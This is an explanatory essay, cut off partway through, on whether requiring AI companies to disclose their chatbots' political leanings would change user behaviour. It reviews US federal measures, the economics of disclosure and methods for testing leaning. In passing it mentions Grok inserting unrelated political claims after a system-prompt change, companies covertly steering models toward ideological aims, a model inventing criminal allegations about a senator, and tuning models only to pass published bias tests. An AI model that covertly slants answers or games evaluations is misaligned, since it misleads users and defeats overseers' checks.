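# Would Mandatory Disclosure of AI Models' Political Leanings Change What Users Do?

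## What a political-leaning disclosure is and what the rules require

A political-leaning disclosure is a statement that tells people which political side an AI model tends to favour. The models are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Most people use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, and some of their questions are about taxes, immigration and candidates for office. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set political neutrality conditions for the models that federal agencies buy. Later proposals also cover products that companies sell to the public.

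Several of these measures work through disclosure. The company must reveal something about how its model behaves or what its developers were aiming for, and the reader decides what to do with the information. A legal duty to disclose this is called a disclosure mandate. Whether a mandate would do any good depends partly on what the company has to reveal and to whom, and partly on whether people change their behavior as a result.

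### What it means for a model to lean

A model's political leaning is a consistent tendency of its answers, on a stated test, to favour one political side. The tendency must be consistent because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so one lopsided reply proves little. The test must be stated because testers can only measure a leaning by asking the model questions and scoring its answers, and the result depends on the questions and the scoring.

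A tester can ask a model for an essay in favour of cutting the top rate of income tax, then ask in the same words for one in favour of raising it. The tester scores both essays for length, quality of argument and number of caveats, and repeats this with several hundred other pairs. If the essays for one side are consistently fuller and less hedged, the model leans to that side on this test. Another tester might ask the same model opinion-poll questions and compare its answers with those of Republican and Democratic voters. The two tests can give different results, so a reader can learn little from the statement "This model leans left" without knowing which test produced it.

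A model can acquire a political leaning without anyone intending it. A language model learns by predicting text, and if one side's arguments are more common or better written in the training data, its answers may favour that side. Developers then refine the model with human feedback, by having people compare pairs of answers and training the model to give the kind they prefer. This training can pass on the political views of these raters, or of whoever wrote their instructions, along with a preference for clear and polite answers.

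Intent is easier to find in the system prompt, the instructions that a company adds to the start of every conversation and that users normally do not see. One sentence there can quickly change a model's political answers. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

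The company whose name is on a product may not have trained the model. A software firm can take a developer's model, write its own system prompt, choose the documents the model consults before answering, and filter the output. Users see the political leaning of the whole system, which a developer's statement about the model alone may not describe.

A model can have a measurable political lean that its company didn't intend, because the lean can come from the training data or the raters. The company could then truthfully deny having steered the model while still selling one that leans. Only some of the rules would cover that case.

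### Three forms of disclosure

A point-of-use label is a short notice that appears while a person is using the product, such as a line under the chat box or a message at the top of an answer about an election. Users do not have to look for it, but it has room for only a sentence or two, which is too little to explain how the model's political leaning was tested.

A standing document is a published text that users have to look for, such as terms of service. AI developers also publish system cards, which are technical reports on how they trained and tested a model, and some publish a system specification, which states how they intend the model to behave. A standing document can include the whole test, with its questions and margins of error, but its readers are likely to be specialists.

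A company can also report to a regulator or a buyer. A government department choosing a chatbot for its staff can ask the supplier for test results, question the results and buy from another supplier. The staff and the public may never see the report.

The form of a disclosure does not determine what it contains. For example, one hypothetical notice could read, "On a public test of 500 paired questions, this assistant wrote the stronger case for the left-wing side 58% of the time." Another could read, "AI can make mistakes and may reflect biases in its training data." The second notice is true of every chatbot on the market, so it gives nobody a reason to trust one less than another. It is boilerplate, standard text that a company publishes to satisfy a rule and that almost nobody reads. A badly drafted mandate could easily lead companies to publish the boilerplate and withhold the test result.

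### From a notice to a changed decision

For a disclosure to change what a user does, the user has to see it, understand it, believe it and act on it. Each step loses people, and the losses multiply:

*share of users who change what they do = share who see the notice × share of those who understand it × share of those who believe it × share of those who act*

Suppose a company with a million users publishes a notice about its model's political leaning. 5% of users (50,000 people) open it, half of those (25,000) understand it, and a fifth of those who understand it (5,000) believe it and act on it. The notice has then changed the behaviour of 0.5% of users.

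Because only 5% of users open this notice, it could not change the behaviour of more than 5%, even if everyone who opened it understood it and acted on it. A label in the chat window could reach more people. If every user saw it and the rates of understanding and action stayed the same, the share who changed their behaviour would rise from 0.5% to 10%. Those rates would probably fall, because people who look for a notice about politics care more about the subject than people who don't. If a quarter of users understood the label and one in twenty of those acted on it, it would change the behaviour of 1.25%. These figures are also invented, but they show how lower rates of understanding and action could offset part of the gain from more people seeing the disclosure.

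A user might act on a disclosure by checking an answer against another source, giving the answer less weight when forming an opinion, or switching to another model. The first two are changes in reliance, meaning how far a person accepts and acts on what a model says.

Checking, discounting and switching require different information. A bare warning such as "this model may be biased" may be enough to prompt some users to check an answer, but it doesn't help them choose a model. To discount an answer sensibly, users need to know which way the model leans and roughly how far. Even then, they may discount an accurate answer, since a model can lean on abortion and still report the unemployment rate correctly. Switching requires a comparison between models, so several companies must publish results from the same test.

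The chain describes a person who reads a notice for themselves. A report to a buyer skips most of those steps, because a procurement officer who reads the test results and picks another supplier changes the model for every employee in the department, without any of them having to read a notice. American policy has so far gone furthest with disclosure to buyers.

### The budget office memo

Executive Order 14319 governs federal purchasing and left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending. OMB director Russell Vought supplied them in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), dated 11 December 2025. The memorandum requires executive agencies to write two principles from the order into their contracts for language models.

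The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the ideological neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user". The second exception works as a small disclosure rule, because it lets a developer build in a partisan judgment that the user can easily find. Vought does not define "readily accessible", so it is unclear whether a paragraph in a published specification would be enough or whether the disclosure would have to appear in the chat itself.

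Agencies must gather enough information from a vendor to judge whether a model complies, and Vought divides that information into two tiers. Under the minimum tier, any agency that invites bids for a language model must request the developer's acceptable-use policy, its model, system or data cards, its user guides, and a way for users to complain about outputs that break the principles. Large developers publish most of this anyway. None of it has to include a political test. Cards often contain benchmark scores, but the developer chooses the benchmarks, so an agency could meet the minimum requirements without seeing any measure of the model's political leaning.

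An agency may go on to the enhanced tier if its planned use calls for more assurance, and Vought singles out models that face the public as a case where it might. Here the agency can ask:

- how the system prompt tells the model to respond when information is incomplete, contradictory or open to individual interpretation;
- which kinds of output the company's filters block;
- what the company changed in order to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal one;
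- what a reseller has added on top of the developer's model;
- the results of the vendor's own bias evaluations and the method behind them, with pairs of prompts on political topics as the example.

The last item is a full disclosure of leaning, with a direction, a size and a stated test. But the agency must choose to request it, and the vendor designs and runs the test and reports the result to the agency. The memo doesn't require either of them to publish it.

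A vendor does have reason to answer carefully. Vought tells agencies to identify the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which supports ending the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies may also use the disclosures to compare competing offers if they announce this when they invite bids. Disclosures written for compliance would then give agencies the comparison they need to switch vendors.

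The memo does not cover national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it there. Agencies need not apply it to models acquired under a free open-source licence, though they should vet those models by their own procedures. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

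### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, has been drafting a standard clause to carry out the same policy. The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March. It would have required contractors to hand over existing documentation of "known biases", which GSA said included political considerations, whenever the government asked. Contractors would also have had to explain how they tested for breaches of the neutrality principle. The government would have kept confidential documents private unless a specific legal requirement compelled their release.

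GSA's March text also lacked the order's exception for judgments that the user can readily find. Under that text, a contractor that intentionally encoded partisan or ideological judgments would have broken the rule even if it had disclosed them.

Industry objected to the draft's breadth, its ban on foreign components and the licence it gave the government, and GSA published a revision on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two versions and finds that GSA softened most of the text but tightened the provisions on unbiased AI. The revision requires contractors to ensure that a system follows the principles, where the March draft required them only to "make commercial efforts to ensure" it. The revision also lists ways ideological content can enter a system, including the selection of training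 data, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), the documents a model retrieves and the system prompt. It drops the March draft's reference to diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma.

Under both versions, a contractor that identifies a change that may materially increase bias in the outputs generally has seven days to tell the government. This comes close to a leaning disclosure, and it applies even when an update shifts a model's answers unintentionally. But it covers only changes, so a model that leaned heavily at the start of the contract and stayed the same would trigger no notice.

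The government could check the contractor's claims by testing the deployed system unannounced with its own benchmarks. According to Pullin and colleagues, it would have to reveal those benchmarks only if it relied on a finding of bias to act against the contractor. Contractors gained some protections in exchange, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). They would not have to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets, and they would receive written notice and a chance to fix the problem before GSA could terminate the contract and charge them for removing the system.

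GSA also split the suppliers into four roles, each with its own duties. A developer trains the model, an operator hosts it, an integrator configures it with system prompts and reference documents, and a service provider delivers the finished product to the government. A leaning can arise at different layers, so this split lets each company answer for its own part. But a contractor may still have to vouch for a developer that has no contract with the government and may not even know that its model serves a federal customer, as Pullin and colleagues point out.

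The revised clause would apply only where a language model processes government data, and it would exempt models inside common commercial products such as word processors. It is still a draft. GSA said it published the draft to gather feedback before any further step, such as formal rulemaking, and the comment period ended on 3 August 2026. Even if GSA adopts the clause unchanged, suppliers would give the information only to the government, so people using the same model at home would not see it.

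### The FTC's proposed statement

The American measure closest to a notice for ordinary users is a draft policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. The commission released the draft on 1 July 2026 and, after a 2–0 vote, invited comments until 31 July (FTC, 2026). It was acting on a second executive order, number 14365 of December 2025, in which President Trump asked it to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

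The commission bases its case on how AI companies advertise. The companies have said or implied that their products aim to give the best answer the technology can produce, so consumers expect accuracy. They have no reason to expect outputs "distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives", a phrase that Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* quotes from the draft. By this reasoning, a company that secretly steers its model towards such an objective misleads consumers. Section 5 of the FTC Act already prohibits deceptive practices, which the commission has long defined as those likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that affects the consumer's decisions.

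Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) reproduces the commission's main example, in which a developer trains a model to bend its answer to a factual question to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. The commission contrasts this with hallucination, in which a language model produces false statements because of its technical limits. Hallucinations do not in themselves raise a problem under Section 5, but a company that misstates how often they happen may be deceiving its customers.

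This theory applies only if someone chose the tilt. A tilt that came from the training data without the developer intending it looks more like a technical limitation than steering, and the commission's reasoning does not clearly cover it. Arnold & Porter nevertheless warns clients that any perceived bias could be enough to start an inquiry. The warning makes sense because an investigator cannot tell from a lopsided answer alone whether anyone intended it.

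The FTC's standard lets a company pursue objectives other than accuracy if it tells people so. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains in *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) that the notice must be prominent and unambiguous enough to change the impression a consumer would otherwise take away. A disclosure "buried in terms of service" or a one-time notice obscured by later marketing may not suffice. The further the company's approach departs from what users expect, the more visible and persistent the notice must be.

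The FTC would judge a notice by the first three of the four steps: whether users see it, understand it and believe it. This is unusual. Vought's memo, for example, can be satisfied by delivering documents. A law against deception cannot extend to the fourth step, because a company has not deceived a user who knows about the steering and carries on anyway.

According to the summary in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the company would have to make clear that it is prioritising objectives different from those that consumers requested or would otherwise expect. It would have to state its aims but not run a political test or publish a score, so two companies could comply with notices that readers could not compare. Such a notice could help a user decide to check or discount an answer, but it would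 do little for a user who wants to choose between models.

How companies would apply the standard on screen is still unclear. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) advises companies that steer their systems to review their terms of service, product descriptions and the screens new users see first. Arnold & Porter list questions that the draft leaves open, including how often a company must repeat a notice at the point of use and how it can explain technical behaviour without overwhelming people. They also ask whether a general statement would be enough, such as one saying that the company designs its outputs to comply with anti-discrimination law. If so, companies would probably just display boilerplate more prominently.

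That example comes from the dispute behind the draft. The commission's main target is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it fears will push developers to alter truthful outputs to avoid liability for discriminatory results. It argues that complying with a state law is no defence to a charge of deception, and that federal law may override a state law that requires deception. The draft therefore serves both consumer disclosure and the commission's contest with the states over who regulates AI. Its opponents also include the think tank TechFreedom, which regards a forced admission of bias as compelled speech.

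Frankfurt Kurnit stress that the policy statement creates no new legal obligations and only signals how the commission means to apply a test it already has. The commission has used that test against AI companies before. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes its order against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado allegedly advertised its model as developed on a broad range of material when it had been trained mainly on academic writing. A chatbot company that advertised political neutrality and secretly built in a partisan slant would presumably face the same kind of charge today, with or without the new statement. However, none of the recent cases that DiResta reviews involves political steering, so this theory remains untested.

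The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appears to still be a proposal as of December 2026. DiResta described it as one on 19 August, after the comment period had closed, and its entry in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, shows no effective date.

### Bills in Congress and the European rule

Two proposals in Congress would create legal duties, but neither has become law. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, has drafted a broad AI bill that would require yearly audits for political bias. In an audit, an outside body checks a model against a set standard, using access the company grants. This could produce a more credible figure than a company's own test, but it informs users only if somebody publishes the result where they will see it. H.R. 8094, a House bill, would require developers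 to disclose information about how they train and evaluate their models. That information could help a researcher trace the source of a leaning, but an ordinary user would have to work out from it how the model is likely to handle a question about gun control, and few would try.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people are clearly informed, no later than their first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. This duty has applied since August 2026. The article also covers deepfakes and the marking of synthetic content, but nothing in it concerns political leaning.

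No law in force in December 2026 appears to require a company to tell consumers which way its model leans politically. European Union rules specify where and when a chatbot notice must appear, but the notice only has to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Under M-26-04, a US agency can ask for measurements of a model's political leaning, but it can keep the results private. If the FTC adopts its draft as written, a company that steers its model on purpose would have to tell users plainly or risk an enforcement action, while a company whose model leans by accident could probably stay silent.

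## Three views of what disclosure would do

No law yet requires companies to tell consumers how their models lean politically, so the debate over such a law is mostly about predictions. Supporters expect users to read the information and leave a model whose politics they dislike. Critics of older disclosure laws expect users to ignore it, as they ignore most notices. Other researchers say users' response depends on whether the information reaches them while they are making a decision, and expect much of the law's effect to come from journalists, advocacy groups and the companies themselves.

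### Users will choose

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former officials of the first Trump administration set up, published the supporters' case in March 2026. *AI Transparency* (Burtell and Mahmood, 2026) begins with an episode two years earlier, when Google's Gemini image generator drew America's Founding Fathers as black women and produced racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Google apologised and replaced the model within three weeks. People caught the error because they know roughly what the Founding Fathers looked like. They can't check an answer about immigration policy in the same way, so they could easily miss a slant in it.

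An AI company knows much more than its users about its model's political leanings. Economists call this an information asymmetry. Their standard example is the sale of a used car, where the seller knows about faults that the buyer can only guess at.

Burtell and Mahmood think the slant is real and mostly left-wing. They cite a study in which 23 of 24 language models came out left of centre across 11 political orientation tests. The exception was a model deliberately trained to lean right. They also think some of the slant is intentional, but the evidence for this is thinner. In April 2025 the investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI should bias its model towards "better policies", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it". Altman seems at least as likely to have been joking as serious.

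Burtell and Mahmood propose that Congress require the largest developers to publish a system specification covering the values they intend the model to have, their policies for different kinds of content, and the changes they make after the initial training. Developers would also have to publish their evaluation methods and their results on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Readers could then compare what a company intended with the results. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish specifications, but Burtell and Mahmood find them too vague for anyone to check a model's behaviour against its developer's stated intentions. A law requiring both the specification and the evaluations could also catch accidental leanings, which the FTC's draft statement probably misses.

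Under the brief's proposal, companies would still choose where to set "the ideological dial", but they would have to tell the American people, who, the brief says, "deserve to know where the dial is set". Consumers could "vote with their feet" if a company turned out to be steering its model towards a political objective. One attraction of the proposal is that Democrats and Republicans could both support it without agreeing on the right setting. A neutrality rule would need an official to decide what neutral means. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014), a review of the economics and psychology of disclosure laws, makes the same point about calorie counts on menus. Diners who want to lose weight can use the numbers, and everyone else can order as before.

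Burtell and Mahmood expect disclosure to have a second benefit, in lawsuits. If companies publish their safeguards and test results, a plaintiff can show that a defendant fell short of industry practice. This would help with some of the harms in their brief, such as the criminal allegations that a Google model invented about Senator Blackburn. It would help less with political leaning, because a voter can't normally sue a company whose chatbot wrote a better essay for the other side. The benefit of disclosing political leaning therefore depends mostly on consumers using the information to choose between models.

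The brief also argues that people have a right to know what values companies build into powerful AI products, even if nobody switches or otherwise acts on the knowledge, because these products must not become a tool for shaping public opinion "without public consent". *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of American transparency laws, puts the Freedom of Information Act in this right-to-know category. The act opens government files because the public ought to be able to see them, and few people would judge it by the share of citizens who file a request.

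Evidence that users ignore notices can't refute the claim that they have a right to know. But that claim supports a weaker rule than the market argument does. A company could satisfy the rule by keeping an accurate and complete document on its website. A right to know gives no particular reason to put a label in the chat window, and someone still has to decide how much expense and clutter the right justifies.

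### Would companies publish it without a law?

The market argument may undercut the case for a law, because if users care about political leaning, a company with a good result already has a reason to publish it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this reasoning in 1981. As Loewenstein and colleagues explain it, a sophisticated buyer who knows that a seller could reveal something will assume the worst if the seller doesn't. This forces the seller to reveal everything, a process economists call unravelling.

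Suppose five companies sell chatbots that score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 on a test of accuracy. Buyers know the five scores but not which company has which. Each company can publish its score, and buyers can check it. Buyers value a silent company's product at the average score of the companies that are still silent.

| Step | Scores of the silent companies | Value buyers put on silence | Who gains by publishing |
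|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 70 and 90 |
| 2 | 10, 30, 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | 10, 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | nobody |

First, the two companies with above-average scores publish, because buyers were undervaluing them. This lowers the average among the silent companies, which gives the middle company a reason to publish, and so on. By the fourth step, buyers know that the one silent company scored 10, so it loses nothing by publishing, and every score becomes public without legislation.

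The reasoning works only if buyers notice that something is missing and ask why. Loewenstein and colleagues doubt that most people do this. Film studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first, usually because they expect bad reviews. Audiences could infer this, yet these films at first do better than films that critics saw and disliked. Similarly, before the United States required nutrition labels, makers of the fattier salad dressings left the fat content off, and their sales fell once the law made them print it. That case gives some support to mandates, since shoppers had apparently not treated a missing label as bad news but did respond to a printed one.

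AI companies also seem to face no penalty from users for not disclosing. Burtell and Mahmood report that most of them publish no specification. If users took that as a sign that a company had something to hide, the companies would presumably have published one by now.

A deeper problem with applying the argument to politics is that people disagree about whether left or right is better, while every buyer in the example prefers 90 to 10.

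Suppose instead that the five models score −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40 on a political test, with negative numbers to the left. Half the users want a model as far left as possible, and the other half want one as far right as possible. Everyone assumes that a model with no published score is at the average, which is 0. If the company at −40 publishes, its model becomes 40 points more attractive to left-wing users and 40 points less attractive to right-wing users. If it sells equally to both groups, it gains nothing by publishing, and the same is true of the other four companies, so unravelling never starts. A company whose customers are mostly conservative might still advertise a right-wing score, but users would learn little from this about the companies that don't publish.

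The result changes if users agree that they want a model close to neutral. They then judge each model by its distance from 0, which is 40, 20, 0, 20 and 40 for the five models, an average of 24. The developers of the three models closer than that publish their scores. After this one step, users can work out that the other two models are both 40 points from neutral. The result therefore depends heavily on whether people would prefer a neutral chatbot or one that shares their politics. Even users who want neutrality would have to agree on where 0 is, and that depends on who wrote the test.

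Supporters of a mandate can reply that companies may keep quiet about their models' leanings even when every user cares about them, because no score pleases everybody. But the same disagreement limits what a mandate could achieve. When buyers agree on quality, publishing scores drives them away from the worst product, but when they disagree, conservatives end up with right-leaning models and progressives with left-leaning ones. Burtell and Mahmood might be content with that, since they want users to have a choice, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped that disclosure would pull models towards the centre.

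### Users will ignore it

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at the universities of Chicago and Michigan, think mandatory disclosure laws almost never work. For *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they searched the statutes of California, Illinois and Michigan and found several hundred disclosure mandates, covering payday lenders, dog breeders and many others. They also surveyed research on whether such mandates help people.

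They concede that modern life forces people into complicated decisions about which the other side knows more, and that information sometimes helps. They object to one technique, in which a lawmaker chooses a standard package of information and orders a company to hand it over. They say this technique "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose", because it depends on lawmakers, companies and readers each doing a long series of things correctly, which is unlikely. In a 2014 account of their later book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

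Part of the problem is the number of disclosures. Lawmakers consider each one separately, so an extra notice always seems like a small burden, but readers have to deal with all of them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider imagine a man called Chris Consumer who reads every disclosure he encounters in one day. He starts with the warnings on his pills and the sticker on his toaster cord, reads 3,350 words of terms before he looks at the sports scores, and falls asleep over his mortgage papers in the evening. The reading makes him miss half the football and doesn't improve his decisions. A statement about political leaning would add to the notices chatbot users already get, which include terms of service, a privacy policy, often a line saying that AI can make mistakes and, in Europe, a notice that they are talking to a machine.

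Length is a separate problem. The Miranda warning, which American police read to suspects before questioning them, averages 96 words, and one researcher cited by Ben-Shahar and Schneider puts the limit of what people can process at under 75. A useful statement of a model's leaning could easily be longer. A lawmaker who cuts it to fit may leave readers with too little information to choose well, but readers stop reading if the lawmaker leaves everything in.

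Using a disclosure also takes skill with numbers. In a standard numeracy test, people work out how often a fair coin will come up heads in 1,000 flips, what 1% of 1,000 is, and how to write 1 in 1,000 as a percentage. In a study of women with above-average literacy, 30% got no answers right and only 16% got all three. To use a notice that a chatbot "wrote the stronger case for the left-wing side 58% of the time", these readers would need to see that an even-handed model would score 50%, then decide whether 8 points is a lot, which many experts would struggle to do. Ben-Shahar and Schneider say that decades of attempts at the usual remedy, simpler writing, have produced little progress. Technical words express complicated ideas briefly, so avoiding them makes the notice longer.

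Companies can also produce misleading numbers while trying to comply. The Clery Act requires American colleges to publish their campus crime figures. A college that hires more police and encourages students to report crimes will record more of them, so a careful college can look more dangerous than a careless one. Political tests could easily have the same fault if each developer designed its own, as vendors may under Vought's memo, because the developer that looked hardest for bias would find the most.

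Some of the psychological evidence that people ignore disclosures comes from Loewenstein and two colleagues. It is more credible because all three call themselves strong proponents of disclosure, and one of them, Sunstein, used to run the White House office that reviews federal regulations. They report that fewer than 3% of consumers read website privacy notices, and that a review of about 400 articles on product warnings found no measurable effect on users' behaviour. Some of this neglect is sensible, since attention is scarce. But people don't fully control what they notice, and they can stop noticing an important fact even when they would benefit from looking at it.

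People also avoid unwelcome information on purpose. Investors check their portfolios more after the market rises than after it falls. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that if a law forces an ice cream parlour to post calories, customers who like ice cream may ignore the numbers. A user who enjoys a chatbot because it agrees with them has a similar reason not to dwell on a notice that it is biased.

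Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that legislatures keep passing disclosure laws because they are so easy to vote for. Such a law costs the treasury almost nothing and appeals both to people who like free markets and to people who like informed choice. The Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968 by 92 votes to 0. When a disclosure fails, its supporters can always say that it needed better wording, so failure tends to produce more disclosure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would recognise this pattern in the promise to reveal a model's political leanings without changing them.

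The critics also argue that a notice can do harm even if nobody reads it. A legislature that has required one may think it has dealt with the problem and drop a better remedy. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict of interest sometimes give more biased advice because they feel the client has had fair warning, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. A developer could reason the same way about a slant it had declared under the exception in Vought's memo.

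Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, tell policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then work out what would help. That is sound advice for mortgages, where a government can ban a dangerous loan, but it is less helpful for a chatbot's politics. The obvious stronger measure is for the government to decide how models should answer political questions, and many people support disclosure precisely to avoid that. The realistic alternative to disclosure may therefore be no rule at all. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could accept this, since they think an ineffective rule does harm that having no rule would avoid. *Defending Disclosure*, a reply to their book in The Regulatory Review, argues that they overreach and pass over many cases in which mandates seem to work.

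### Others will use it

Fung, Graham and Weil compared eight American policies, including nutrition labels, company accounts, pollution reports and restaurant hygiene grades, to explain why some mandates work and others don't. They describe a working mandate as a cycle that can break at any point. The company publishes information, users take it into account and act differently, and the company notices and changes what it does.

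Disclosure can also change behaviour in the wrong way. They give the example of a shopper who reads the label on a packet of cookies. The shopper may ignore the label, and then the policy has no effect. Or the shopper may switch to a cookie with less sugar but more saturated fat, which changes behaviour without improving anyone's health. The policy succeeds only if the shopper ends up with a better diet.

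Applying this to chatbots requires knowing what the policy is meant to achieve. A user might learn that a model leans left and switch to one that leans equally far right. The policy has then worked if its aim was to let people choose, but not if its aim was to expose them to less slanted information. Fung and colleagues say that every disclosure policy needs a specific purpose, and supporters of disclosing models' political leanings have not agreed on one.

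Users will act on information only if it becomes part of how they ordinarily make decisions. It must be useful to them, understandable, and available in a convenient form when and where they decide. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets these conditions, but data sheets on workplace chemicals do not. One study found that workers could understand only about 60% of what the sheets contain, and a worker who understands the danger may still have no other job to go to. Many chatbot users are in a similar position because their employer chose the product. Others may have picked a chatbot because it came with their phone, and they would see a notice inside the chat only after they had decided.

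Fung and colleagues favour simple ratings only under certain conditions. A letter grade works for restaurants because diners trust the inspectors and all want a clean kitchen. They warn that a simple score can confuse people when knowledge is changing quickly or is in dispute, or when people want different things from the same information. The American government's colour-coded terrorism alerts failed partly because citizens who learned that the level was yellow did not know what to do. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, go further and say that policymakers must look for another approach where no agreed measure exists. By these standards, a left-right score is a poor choice for the general public, because experts dispute the tests and users want different results.

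The same researchers do think complicated data can be useful even if most people never look at it. In 1975 Congress made American banks report their mortgage lending, and the reports later broke down loans by race, gender, income and neighbourhood. They were of little use to someone applying for a mortgage, but community groups, economists and regulators analysed them and found strong evidence of racial discrimination. Advocacy groups took that evidence to the banks and negotiated more lending to the people the banks had neglected, which helped many borrowers who had never heard of the reports.

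A mandate on political leaning could work this way if companies had to publish the prompts, the answers and the scoring. A university could then rerun the test, a newspaper could report which models did worst on which issues, and a company buying a chatbot for its staff could compare suppliers. Burtell and Mahmood emphasize consumers, but they also expect some of this. They want child-safety groups to translate technical results into guidance for parents, as happens with film ratings.

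Unlike parents, who largely agree on what they want to protect children from, partisans disagree about what counts as bias. Groups that interpret disclosures solve the problem of difficult data, but Weil and colleagues warn that these groups may have their own agendas. A conservative think tank and a progressive one could publish opposite verdicts on the same results, and most readers would probably believe the one they already trusted.

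Companies also read their own disclosures. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, found that the most important condition for success is that both users and disclosers factor the information into their decisions. For example, when American law began to require reports on toxic releases, some chemical companies cut their pollution before the public or the press had reacted.

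Loewenstein and colleagues call this the telltale heart effect, after Edgar Allan Poe's story of a murderer who confesses because he imagines the police can hear his victim's heart beating under the floor. They see signs of it in restaurant menus and household appliances, where producers seem to have responded to disclosure more than customers did. This makes no sense if companies care only about profit, because a company loses nothing by publishing a bad number that its customers ignore. They suspect that companies overestimate how closely people are watching, or feel guilty. They also wonder whether the effect will last once companies discover few people are looking.

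The most hopeful effect of disclosing political leaning may be on developers. A developer that knew it would have to publish a score might retrain its model beforehand, and every user would get the new version, even those who never read the disclosure. But the developer might fix only what the test measures. Weil and colleagues report that hospitals which must disclose some aspects of patient safety may let unreported risks grow or discourage high-risk patients. A developer could likewise tune a model to be even-handed on 500 published questions and leave its other answers unchanged.

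### What evidence could settle

The only value on which the three views differ is the right to know. Their other differences are about facts, and some kinds of evidence deserve more trust than others. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that studies in which people say what they would do with a notice tend to exaggerate its effect, because promising to act is easier than acting and a notice stands out more in an experiment than on a crowded screen. Field experiments are better, though in 2014 the researchers knew of none that examined how customers and companies respond to each other.

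Six questions matter most:

1. Can anyone state a model's leaning briefly without misleading people? A point-of-use label depends on it. Researchers and professional buyers could work with pages of results, so a mandate aimed at them could survive if the answer is no.
2. Do people read disclosures? If hardly anyone does, consumers can't vote with their feet, but companies might still change their models.
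3. Do those who read them decide differently? A user can understand perfectly well that a model leans left and go on relying on it exactly as before.
4. Would users switch models, and towards what? If they prefer neutral models, disclosure would reward companies for moving to the centre. If they prefer models that agree with them, it could reward companies for moving away from it.
5. Do companies change a product because they must disclose something about it? Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case is weakest if they do, since their main evidence is about readers. It matters too whether the product improves or only its score.
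6. Can outsiders do the job better? Anyone can put paired questions to a public chatbot today and publish the results. If independent evaluators already do this well, a mandate is worth having only for what they can't get from outside, such as the system prompt, the instructions to raters and the results of the company's own tests.

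## Whether a model's leaning can be stated in a label

A label in a chat window could state a model's political leaning if that leaning held steady from test to test and from user to user. A car's fuel economy fits on a sticker because regulators settled on one test, and the same car gets about the same result each time. Most tests of large language models put most of them somewhat left of centre, but the results vary much more on how far left the models lean, on which subjects and with which users.

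### Quizzes

The oldest way to measure a model's political leaning is to give it a quiz written for people. The best known is the Political Compass, a website with 62 statements and four possible answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A tester makes the model answer every statement, and the site converts the answers into a position on two scales, one for economics and one for personal freedom.

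A German voting guide shows more clearly how answers become a score. Before each major election, Germany's civic education agency publishes the Wahl-O-Mat, which asks voters whether they agree with a list of statements and tells them which parties gave similar answers. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, put the 38 statements from that year's federal election to several open models. They counted "yes" as 0, "neutral" as 1 and "no" as 2, and calculated how closely each model agreed with each party:

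*agreement = average, over all statements, of 1 − (gap between the two answers ÷ 2)*

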